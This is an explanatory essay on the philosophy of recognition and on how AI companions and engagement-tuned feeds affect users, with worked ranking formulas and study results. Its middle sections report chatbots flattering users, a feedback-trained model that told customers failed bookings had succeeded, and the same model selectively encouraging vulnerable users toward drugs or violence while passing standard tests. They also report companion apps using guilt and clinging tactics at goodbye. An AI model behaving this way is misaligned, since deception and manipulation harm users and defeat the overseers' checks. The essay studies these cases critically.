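# How AI companions and personalised feeds built for engagement affect people's sense of being recognised

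## What is recognition, and why would people look for it in a chatbot or a feed?

In philosophy and social theory, a person is recognised when another party, whom they accept as a relevant judge, regards them as a person who matters, has standing or has merit. People get recognition mostly from family, friends, colleagues and the law. Many now also look for it in AI companions, which are chatbots used for friendship, romance or emotional support, and in personalised feeds, which are the streams of posts and videos that social platforms select for each user. Companies often tune both to increase engagement, measured by things such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Researchers have recently begun to test how this affects people's view of themselves, their loneliness, their dependence on the software and the information they take in.

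A woman quarrels with her sister and types the whole story into a chatbot. The chatbot picks out the remark that hurt her and asks what she had hoped to hear instead, and she feels understood. A man posts a photograph of a table he spent the winter building, then checks his phone every few minutes to count the likes. He is pleased when it reaches forty, but when the number stays there he begins to wonder whether the table is any good. Both of them want somebody to see and value something about them, which is hurt in her case and skill in his.

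The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* separates three meanings of "recognise": grasping a fact (recognising a mistake), identifying something (recognising a friend in the street) and acknowledging someone's status, achievements or rights. Philosophers of recognition use the third meaning. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face only identifies her, and so does a chatbot that greets a returning user by name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, which Mattias Iser revised in July 2026, says that recognising a person for some feature means viewing her positively for having it, and often being obliged to treat her accordingly.

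### Why people are supposed to need it

The modern discussion of recognition goes back to Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), which claims that a self-conscious being exists as one only through another's acknowledgement. On Hegel's view, a person cannot come to know herself as a free agent just by looking inward. She needs another free agent to treat her as one, and she has to do the same in return: "Action from one side only would be useless."

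Hegel illustrates the point with a fight in which two people stake their lives on forcing the other to acknowledge them. If one dies, the survivor has nobody to acknowledge him. If one gives in, he becomes the other's bondsman. The winner then has recognition on demand, but it is worthless to him because it comes from someone he has reduced to a dependant. One could compare the bondsman to a chatbot that never refuses, although this assumes that there is somebody in the chatbot to dominate, which is a separate and difficult question.

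In *The Politics of Recognition* (first published in 1992), Charles Taylor argues that a person's identity is shaped partly by how other people see her, and that a demeaning view can do her real harm. The main examples are women in patriarchal societies, Black people in white ones and colonised peoples. Taylor reports arguments by feminists and others that some people in these groups came to believe the low opinion others had of them, and so could not take new opportunities even when the outward obstacles were gone. Taylor therefore calls recognition "a vital human need". The essay made this idea famous but did not test it empirically.

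It does supply a mechanism. People learn the words and gestures they use to define themselves from those who matter to them, and they continue that conversation in their heads long after a parent has died or a friend has moved away. Taylor also mentions the hermit, who addresses God, and the solitary artist, who addresses an audience that may not exist yet. The man with the table is in a similar position, because he has posted to whoever might be out there.

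Taylor also offers an explanation of why people have to seek recognition. In a society of fixed ranks, a person's station settled who she was and brought a kind of recognition with it. Once people believe that each of them has an original way of being human, which they must find for themselves, they have to win recognition from others, "and the attempt can fail". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Iser describes how the old notion of honour split into equal respect, which everyone now receives, at least on paper, and esteem, which depends on achievement. Nobody can be sure how much esteem they deserve, and Iser notes that some authors think this insecurity made intimate love and friendship so important in private life.

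### Love, respect and esteem

Axel Honneth, a German philosopher in the Frankfurt School tradition, gives the most developed account of recognition. *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition* (Honneth, 1995) distinguishes three forms of recognition, each of which enables people to take a particular attitude towards themselves.

Love covers close friendships and family ties as well as romance. It confirms that a person's needs and feelings count, and it supports self-confidence, in the basic sense of trusting that one may voice a need at all. Honneth draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, in whose account a small infant does not yet tell itself apart from its mother, who meets every need almost at once. She then gradually returns to her own life and starts to leave the child waiting, which makes it furious. As Ikäheimo (2022) summarises the story in *Recognition and the Human Life-Form*,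 the child has to discover that its mother is an independent person and still loves it. On this account, the child's confidence comes from being loved by someone independent, so a carer wholly under its control could not have provided it. Honneth even ties love to the physical existence of particular other people.

Respect is recognition of a person as the equal of everyone else, able to judge and to answer for what she does, and it supports self-respect. It is usually expressed through rights. Kindness, however dependable, is not enough for respect. Honneth borrows a thought experiment from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined a place called Nowheresville where people are unusually kind to each other but nobody has any rights. The inhabitants may live as comfortably as anyone does now, but they cannot claim anything as their due, and Feinberg thought that without this they could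 not look each other in the eye as equals.

Esteem is recognition of a person's particular traits and abilities, and it supports self-esteem. It depends on shared values, since people can admire a well-made table only if they care about tables, patience or work done by hand. Ikäheimo points out that esteeming someone for what she contributes looks much like valuing her as a means, which people don't morally demand from one another. Ikäheimo's solution is gratitude. If B acts for A's sake and A is grateful, A's appreciation is more than a user's satisfaction with a tool. The problem matters for feeds, where a platform may value a person's posts only because they keep other people scrolling. Valuing a person only as a means is one kind of misrecognition, and the others are ignoring her and reducing her to a type.

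In Honneth's terms, the woman with the chatbot wants something like love, and the man with the table wants esteem. Neither has asked for respect, a form of recognition that is easy to overlook.

### A formula, and a teacher to try it on

In 2002 the Finnish philosopher Heikki Ikäheimo summarised the structure these theories share in one line, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: A takes B as C in the dimension of D, and B takes A as a relevant judge. For example, a teacher (A) takes a pupil (B) to be a gifted writer (C). The dimension (D) is esteem, rather than legal rights or love, because the teacher is judging her abilities. The pupil believes the teacher can tell good writing from bad. When he writes "this is very good" on her essay and means it, he has recognised her.

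Any of three changes would spoil this example of recognition. First, the teacher might not have read the essay and might write the same comment on everybody's. The pupil would go home just as happy, but he would not take her to be a gifted writer, or anything else in particular. Second, he might mean every word, but she has seen him praise an essay that another pupil copied. She no longer trusts his judgement of writing, so his sincere praise does nothing for her. Third, he might admire her prose but compliment her handwriting. She would believe him and trust his judgement, but he would still have missed what she hoped he would see.

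People tend to forget that recognition depends on who is judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a king who orders his subjects to acknowledge his superiority and punishes those who do not. Their bowing gives him no recognition, because they have no choice. The judge also needs to know something about what is being judged. In discussing respect for other cultures, the encyclopedia notes that esteeming something one knows little about, or against one's own convictions, is arguably not esteem at all, and is insulting as well. Whether a program can recognise anyone is a question for later, but a pupil can certainly treat it as a judge, as they would a teacher.

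### Feeling recognised, being recognised, being better off

The sense of recognition is a person's feeling that someone sees, understands and values her, whether or not anyone does. The feeling needs its own name because a person can have it without being recognised, as when a teacher praises a pupil's essays without reading them. A pupil can also lack the feeling when her teacher admires her but never shows it.

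Neither feeling recognised nor being recognised guarantees that a person is better off. Unearned praise may cheer a student up for a week and leave her badly prepared for an examination. Genuine recognition can also do harm. A nurse whose colleagues rightly think her indispensable might work herself ill for that reason. In *On the Ambivalence of Recognition*, Laitinen considers the worry that even adequate recognition may in some ways harm the person who receives it.

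Philosophers disagree about how much the feeling of being recognised matters. Honneth thinks it matters a great deal, because people can build confidence, self-respect and self-esteem only by experiencing others' recognition. Nancy Fraser, an American political philosopher, instead locates misrecognition in social arrangements that stop some people from taking part as equals, which she considers indefensible whether or not they damage anyone's mind. Ikäheimo (2009), in *A Vital Human Need*, argues on different grounds that psychological harm cannot be all that matters, since being a person in the full sense consists partly in how others regard one. If Honneth is right, software that reliably produced the feeling might help people build confidence, self-respect and self-esteem, at least for a while, but if Fraser or Ikäheimo is right, it could give everyone the feeling without giving them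 the recognition they lacked.

Three related things are easy to mistake for recognition. One is approval, a favourable verdict on something a person has done or thinks. Suppose the woman had rung a friend about the quarrel, and the friend had said, "I think you were unfair to her." The friend withholds approval, but she treats the woman as somebody who can hear a reason and answer for herself. This is close to what Ikäheimo means by respect, which is taking someone as a co-authority on the norms that people share. A listener who agrees with everyone approves of them without respecting them in this way.

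Attention is also different from esteem, since a video can get a million views from people who think its maker is a fool. The two can occur together, as they do in a passage by Rousseau that Taylor quotes. Rousseau imagines the first human gatherings, where people began to look at one another and to want others to look at them, and where the best singer or dancer, the most handsome and the strongest were the most highly regarded. He considered this the first step towards inequality and vice.

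Loneliness is the painful sense of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. A surgeon whom the whole hospital admires may still be lonely, and someone living alone may feel less lonely with the radio on, even though a radio cannot recognise anyone. So a finding that a chatbot eases loneliness does not settle whether its users feel recognised, or vice versa.

Questionnaires cannot measure recognition directly, so experimenters measure feelings close to it. Most of the chatbot experiments measure feeling heard, which is people's sense that a listener has understood, accepted and valued what they said. Perceived partner responsiveness, a measure from research on close relationships, is people's belief that a partner understands, values and cares for them. Mattering is people's sense that others notice them and care what becomes of them. Some teams made their own scales. *Neural steering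 vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long British trial of chatbots that the researchers had set to be more or less warm and personal. Each week the researchers measured "perceived understanding", which combined feeling connected, feeling understood and feeling that the AI was aware of one's thoughts and feelings.

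All of these scales measure only B's side of the formula. A high score means that someone feels understood, whether or not they actually are. The scales also cover Honneth's three forms of recognition unevenly. Feeling heard and partner responsiveness are closest to love, mattering spans love and esteem, and respect is hardly measured, so an experiment using these scales could miss a loss of respect altogether.

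### What companions and feeds are

Replika, which launched in 2017, is the standard example of a product sold for companionship. Users give their Replika a name and an appearance, and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. They can talk to it by voice, and it keeps a memory of earlier conversations. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people turned to it when they were distressed or when human company was hard to find; use surged during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

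People can use a chatbot as a companion even if it isn't labelled as one. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 heavy users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 30. About half of those surveyed used Replika and half used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant. Some people used Replika to help with writing, and some confided in ChatGPT about their feelings, regardless of what the companies had meant the products for. Both groups liked that their chatbot had qualities of a good friend, such as emotional resonance and replies fitted to them, and that it was always available and endlessly tolerant, as no friend is. A study of heavy users can't show how common any of this is, but it does show why "AI companion" has to mean a use rather than a product. By that definition, the woman with the quarrel had a companion that evening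 even if she had opened the program to fix a spreadsheet.

These two attractions partly explain why people look for recognition in a chatbot or a feed. Recognition from other people is scarce and uncertain, as Taylor's history would suggest. A sister may be asleep or angry, or may have heard it all before. A chatbot replies within seconds at any hour, and the user risks very little by telling it something shameful.

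A personalised feed has a different appeal. The platform's software predicts which posts each user is likely to engage with and puts those first. Since nobody sees everything, these predictions also determine whose posts get seen. This is called personalised amplification, and the next section covers how companies tune it. The person who posts quickly gets a public count of likes. Part of its appeal may be that a society whose members value different things has no agreed judge of esteem, but anyone can count likes. The man with the table, however, does not know what his forty likes mean. They are a very good response if the software showed the photograph to sixty people, but if it showed it to six thousand, most of them scrolled past. And if he does not know who the forty people are, he cannot say whether he accepts them as judges of carpentry.

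### How many people do this

The best figures for companionship come from a survey by Kirk and colleagues of 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, before their trial began. A third said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used AI designed for companionship. These figures could be somewhat high, because people who volunteer to talk to a chatbot for a month may like chatbots more than other people do.

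Younger people were more likely to have sought this kind of conversation. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a fifty-year-old's odds were roughly half a twenty-year-old's. Heavy users of AI in general were eleven times as likely as others to have done so.

Estimates for teenagers are higher but rougher. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of teenagers in the United States use AI for companionship. That is about double the figure for British adults, though the two figures cover different countries and ages and perhaps count different things as companionship. Such figures are also a poor guide to how often people use AI this way. Among the British adults who had turned to AI for company or support in the past year, only about one in eight did so every day.

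## How does tuning for engagement change what chatbots say and feeds show?

When the man posted the photograph of his table, software calculated whom to show it to. Most large platforms use a version of this calculation, which is simple enough to do by hand.

### How a feed puts posts in order

When a user opens her feed, the platform's software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble what she has engaged with before. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely she is to take each of several actions on each post, such as liking it or replying to it. The company has given every action a weight, a number that sets how much the action counts. The software multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

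score = sum, over all actions, of (weight × predicted probability)

A personalised feed sorts posts by score and shows the user the highest-scoring ones first. Whatever she likes, replies to or scrolls past is used to train the feed's model, so her responses affect what it shows her later.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A is the photograph of the table, and the model predicts a 10% chance that she will like it and a 1% chance that she will reply. Its score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20. Post B argues that handmade furniture is a waste of money. She has a 4% chance of liking it and a 5% chance of replying, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.54. Post B ranks first, although she is less than half as likely to like it. If replies and likes had equal weight, post A would rank first, with 0.11 to post B's 0.09. With these probabilities, post B ranks first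 whenever a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes. A company can therefore change what millions of people see by changing these weights.

X, formerly Twitter, has published more about the numbers behind its feed than any other large platform. It first released code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard system for predicting engagement. The formula with its weights was more important, because no major platform had published one before. It was not in the code because the company adjusted the weights too often to keep them there. Narayanan approved of the high weight the formula gave to the chance that a user would reject a post. He also approved that it apparently ignored dwelling, which means pausing on a post while scrolling, because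 he worried that people cannot help staring at some things they would never choose to like or share.

X published the next large release on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised it, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that the company left out the model's weights this time "for security reasons", and also left out the data behind the model. Researchers told Engadget that nobody could audit the feed from what remained. In the notes to a further release on 15 May, X (2026) listed fifteen actions that its model predicts. Four count against a post: marking it "not interested", and blocking, muting or reporting its author. The other eleven now include dwelling on the post.

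X finally published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report, wrote that copying a link to a post counted forty times as much as liking it. The weights have since changed. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI, put a like at 0.708 in early December, a reply between two people who follow each other at 20, and "not interested" at −55.72, down from −43.2 in August. On those figures, a 1% chance that a reader will click "not interested" cancels a 79% chance that she will like the post. Mick also found labels for posts written to attract replies, which are meant to remove the points those posts would get for predicted replies. The final switch for turning this on is not in the public code, so it may not be on yet.

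X's feed heavily penalises posts that it predicts people will reject, so it does not simply promote whatever provokes them. But the model can only count actions. When a carpenter admires the joints of the table, thinks well of the man who cut them and scrolls on, the post's score reflects only the second or two he spent looking.

### How a chatbot comes to please

Companies tune a chatbot by rewarding some answers over others, since it has no list of posts to sort. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developers' system rates them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the highly rated ones, so what it says depends on where the ratings come from.

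The ratings used to train chatbots often come from paid annotators, who compare answers and say which is better. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these ratings, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. But annotators tend to like being agreed with. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work which found that language models tend to confirm their users' beliefs. There was some evidence that training on ratings contributed to this, but it was unclear how much was due to the ratings and how much to the text the models were first trained on.

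Ratings can also come from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. These ratings cost the company nothing and reflect what actual customers want, but users have a stake in the answer. A woman who describes a quarrel with her sister has a reason to want the sister to be in the wrong, while an annotator reading about it has no particular reason to. Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, whereas users may have told it a great deal about themselves.

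On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and by the next day everyone had it. Among several changes, the developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the case warrants). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

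Before OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update, its automated tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

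OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the effect of the thumbs-up data can't be separated from that of the other changes. Williams and colleagues had isolated this effect in a simulation the year before. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models simulating users. Within a few rounds, in conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When it acted as a booking assistant and its booking tool failed, it told customers that their tickets were booked, because they reacted badly to news of an error.

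Every simulated user in those runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic because many people in therapy would mark down a counsellor who told them to get drunk. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment, and this time only users described as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot gave a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held when the descriptions did not say outright that anyone was gullible.

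Such a model is hard to detect, because it scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it did before the training. The obvious remedies did not work well. Using safety examples for up to three-quarters of the training data helped little. Having another model filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk customers out of their trips, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

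The experiment's weak point is its users, whose feedback followed rules the researchers wrote. It therefore cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for egging them on. The researchers answer that the number hardly matters, since one user in fifty was enough for the chatbot to learn the behaviour. This seems right, although a real chatbot's training also includes many other rewards that discourage this. The experiment does show that the same training can teach a chatbot both to fit its replies closely to a person, which Manoli and colleagues' heavy users valued, and to exploit that person.

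### Training on use itself

A company can reward a chatbot directly for how much people use it, rather than for signs of approval such as a thumbs-up. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this on its companion app, Chai, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

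The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model that is tiny by current standards, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversational data had made it dull. They then trained a smaller model on logs of real chats to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted chance of continuing the conversation. Only this selection step was tuned for engagement. In live tests, conversations were about 50% longer than with the same chatbot without the selection step when the predicting model had been trained on 12 million examples. The best gain given in the abstract is 70%.

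Irvine and colleagues also followed new users for thirty days. They tried training the model to predict different things, including whether the user would keep chatting and whether she would accept a reply or press a button to get a different one.

| What the model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
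| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in people who came back. Raising one measure of engagement can therefore do little for another, and a company has to decide which one to pursue. When the team trained the predicting model to look for replies that users would give the top rating of four stars, conversations grew by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Avoiding replies that would get one star lengthened conversations by 8.7%.

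The researchers assumed that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves, and did not measure whether anyone felt better or less lonely. The paper is also three years old, and Chai may work differently now. It is still unusually direct evidence, because a companion company reports that it chose replies to keep customers talking and that the method worked.

### What happens at goodbye

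A companion app built to keep people talking is likely to try to do so when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They began with logs from three chatbots and found that people said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still reply.

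The team then tested six popular apps. On each app, they had GPT-4o play a user 200 times, chatting for four exchanges and then saying something like "I think I'll log off now". On five of the apps, the researchers coded an average of 37% of the replies to the farewell as emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

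To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five lines taken from the apps, and participants could then leave or stay. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they were to stop using an app that behaved this way.

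| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after it | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claim that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hint of something still to be told | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
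| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

(The shares come to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. A few others simply ignored the goodbye, and the experiments left that tactic out.)

Every tactic kept people longer than an ordinary farewell did. The hint was by far the most effective. When Jessie said there was one more thing to tell, people stayed out of curiosity, for 98 seconds on average instead of 16. The other lines worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. De Freitas and colleagues read a sample of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one participant who suggested talking again after eight that evening, just after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm.

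People resented some of this. Several participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot was clingy or possessive, and a few compared it to a former partner. In the ratings, the restraint and the claim of hurt put people off most. The hint of something to come held people longest, but it made them no more likely to want to quit than a plain "that's all for now". Although they rated it as more manipulative than the plain reply, they apparently didn't mind. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have no reason to drop it.

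The paid participants each had a single conversation with a chatbot they had no attachment to, so the figures may be quite different for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

In a test where another program played the user, the apps produced lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" after four short exchanges. This line assures the user that she matters, and mattering is one of the feelings that questionnaires measure as a proxy for recognition.

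### Which products companies are known to tune for engagement

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companion apps typically make money from engagement and so have an incentive to discourage people from leaving. That is a reason to suspect that all five apps were tuned to keep users, but it doesn't show that they were. Several of the apps have many different characters, users write the ones on Character.ai, and a language model could have learned to play possessive lovers from fiction without being tuned to retain users. The evidence from Chai also weakens the suspicion, since Chai is documented to have been tuned for engagement but had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes of the five.

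There is strong evidence that X's feed is tuned for engagement, because the company has published the formula, and that Chai was in 2023. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) says that XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, has also been explicitly optimised for engagement, citing a 2020 paper. It is fairly safe to infer that other large feeds are too, since Narayanan called Twitter's system the kind that most major platforms use, though outsiders mostly cannot see their weights.

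OpenAI has said that it trained ChatGPT on users' approval and that it looks at usage patterns when it tests an update on a small group. It has not said that it trains the model to lengthen conversations, and the April 2025 episode is not evidence that it does. Replika, Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz are presumably tuned for engagement, but this is an inference from how they make money and, more weakly, from how they behave when someone leaves.

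### Is engagement what people want?

Even when nobody makes people stay, higher engagement may not mean that a company has given them more of what they want, because people want things in more than one way. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. The cigarette satisfies her present desire but frustrates her considered preference, meaning the desire she would stand by if she thought about it. A log of clicks and minutes records what people did in the moment, but not which desire was behind it.

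People may use a feed more because it is worth more to them or because it is harder to put down, and a system tuned only to increase use will produce whichever increase is easier to get. Suppose one version of a feed shows a man his friends' news, which he reads for ten minutes and is glad he did. Another shows him strangers' quarrels, which he reads for forty minutes before wishing he had most of that time back. Measured by time spent, the second version is four times as good, so the system would favour it even if the platform's staff neither intended this nor knew about it.

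Sometimes the more valuable answer leads the user to chat less. The best reply to the woman who quarrelled with her sister might be to suggest that she ring her sister that evening. If she stopped chatting to do so, the reply would have counted as a failure under the label Chai used for continued chatting, because she sent no further message.

In the goodbye experiment that used only the hint, people who received it stayed longer and sent more messages than people who got an ordinary farewell. But both groups expected to enjoy the rest of the conversation equally, at about 57 out of 100.

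Defenders of engagement reasonably reply that people mostly come back to things because they are useful or pleasant. Chai's users returned most often when the app avoided replies they would have rejected. As OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Companies also look beyond raw use. X subtracts points for posts people would rather not see, and after the April 2025 update OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. For someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed, what she uses and what she values may be nearly the same.

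The reply is weaker when people come for comfort or approval, because the pleasant answer can differ from the useful one and the user may not find out for weeks. The GPT-4o update had passed a kind of satisfaction test, because the people who tried it liked it. Measuring over a longer period would catch some of these cases but not all, because someone who opens an app every night for a month adds the same amount to its retention figures whether she values it or has tried to quit. To tell the two apart, a company would have to ask people, away from the app, whether they were glad of the time they had spent on it, and then train on the answers. Neither the fifteen actions X listed in May 2026 nor the targets Chai tested in 2023 include such a measure.

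## Do people feel recognised by a chatbot?

Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may feel understood. The chatbot's words and her beliefs about what wrote them may both contribute to that feeling, and in ordinary use she can't tell their effects apart. Psychologists separate them by showing people a reply that a chatbot wrote and saying that a person wrote it, or the other way round.

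These experiments mostly found that chatbots' replies make people feel more heard than human strangers' replies do, but that people feel less heard once they believe a chatbot wrote the reply. It is much less clear whether this drop fades as people get used to chatbots.

### The reply and the label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) started this line of work with *AI can help people feel heard*. They asked people recruited online to describe aloud a complicated situation in their lives. Some then received a reply from another participant, whom the researchers had asked to make them feel understood. Others received a reply from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, cut to a similar length. Regardless of who wrote the reply, the researchers told some readers that it came from a person and others that it came from Bing Chat. The 456 people who finished then rated how much the reply made them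 feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

The team published its data, which a Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, uses to calculate the size of each effect. The figures below are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other.

| What people rated | Gain when AI wrote the reply | Loss when the label said AI |
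|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| How accurately the reply captured what they had said | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Connection to the responder | 4.1% | 7.9% |

On a seven-point scale, people felt roughly 0.6 of a point more heard when a chatbot wrote the reply, and 0.7 less heard when the reply was labelled as a chatbot's. The label lowered ratings of human-written replies as much as chatbot-written ones. Wakslak said in a USC press release (2024) that the two effects essentially cancelled out. People who knew their reply came from a chatbot therefore felt about as heard as people who knew theirs came from a human stranger. This comparison is the closest to the situation of people with AI companions, who know they are talking to an AI.

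Labelling the reply as AI-generated hardly changed whether people thought it showed an understanding of the facts, but it made them feel much less connected. People can apparently think a chatbot has described their problem exactly and still feel that nobody is there.

Bing Chat's replies did well partly because it was better than the human responders at judging which emotions people had felt. Yin and colleagues also had outsiders rate the replies, and found that the chatbot kept to emotional support while people tended to offer practical suggestions. If a woman describes a quarrel and a stranger advises her to send flowers, the advice may be right, but it doesn't show her that the stranger understands why she is upset.

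### The same words, credited to a person

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people read AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences. The only difference was whether the reply was labelled as human or AI. People who thought a human had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading it. The result held for short and long replies, different response delays and several language models.

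Labelling a reply as AI-written makes people rate it as slightly less empathic. In the first study the gap was 0.34 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically differ from one person to the next. Dora Zhao repeated that study with a newer model and 272 people, and found a gap of 0.47 (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, 2025). Both groups in her study rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so people still found them empathic when they were labelled as AI.

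Rubin and colleagues then varied the kind of empathy in the replies. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference when replies showed an understanding of what the person felt, but it mattered when they claimed to share the feeling or to care about the person. This matches the pattern in Yin and colleagues' data. The reaction is sensible, because a program may well work out that someone is sad, but "my heart aches for you" is a claim about the speaker's own feelings, and most readers don't believe it from a chatbot.

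Some people who had been told that a human wrote their reply suspected that AI had helped, and the more they suspected it, the less empathic they found the reply. Suspicion may have lowered their ratings, or a reply that felt cold may have made them suspect AI. Zhao found no reliable effect of suspicion, though in a much smaller sample. The experiment in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* provides better evidence because the researchers decided whether the advice was credited to a human, AI or both. Readers rated advice credited to a human working with AI as no more empathic than advice credited to AI alone, and both scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below advice credited to a human.

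If that holds outside medicine, chatbots could make people feel less recognised by each other. If the woman suspects that ChatGPT wrote her sister's long, graceful apology, she may value it less than two clumsy lines her sister wrote herself, even if her sister meant every word of it.

### What people choose

Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some would have waited days or weeks. Those who waited expected a human to understand them better, care more and leave them less lonely. Some chose to wait even when a person would only read what they had written and not reply. They couldn't have been waiting for comforting words, so they seem to have wanted to be known to somebody.

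Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, studied whether people choose to receive empathy from a human or an AI. In three of their four studies, people imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth study, 148 people wrote about six situations of their own and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. The researchers then obtained real replies to up to two of each person's situations.

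| Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: undergraduate assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Study 2: undergraduate assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| Study 3: crisis responders, and members of the public picked for their empathy | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| Study 4: strangers recruited online, answering one person each | 58.4% | 0.26 |

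(The ratings are for feeling heard, except in Study 1, which combined several questions about the quality of the reply.)

People preferred humans in every study and yet felt more heard by the AI. These results are compatible if people want something from a human reply that the ratings don't measure, though Wenger and colleagues call them a paradox. The preference for humans was mild, and the 57% figure is hard to interpret because anyone who has to choose between two decks twenty times will probably try both out of curiosity. Participants also differed widely, with about a quarter of those in the first and last studies choosing AI most of the time.

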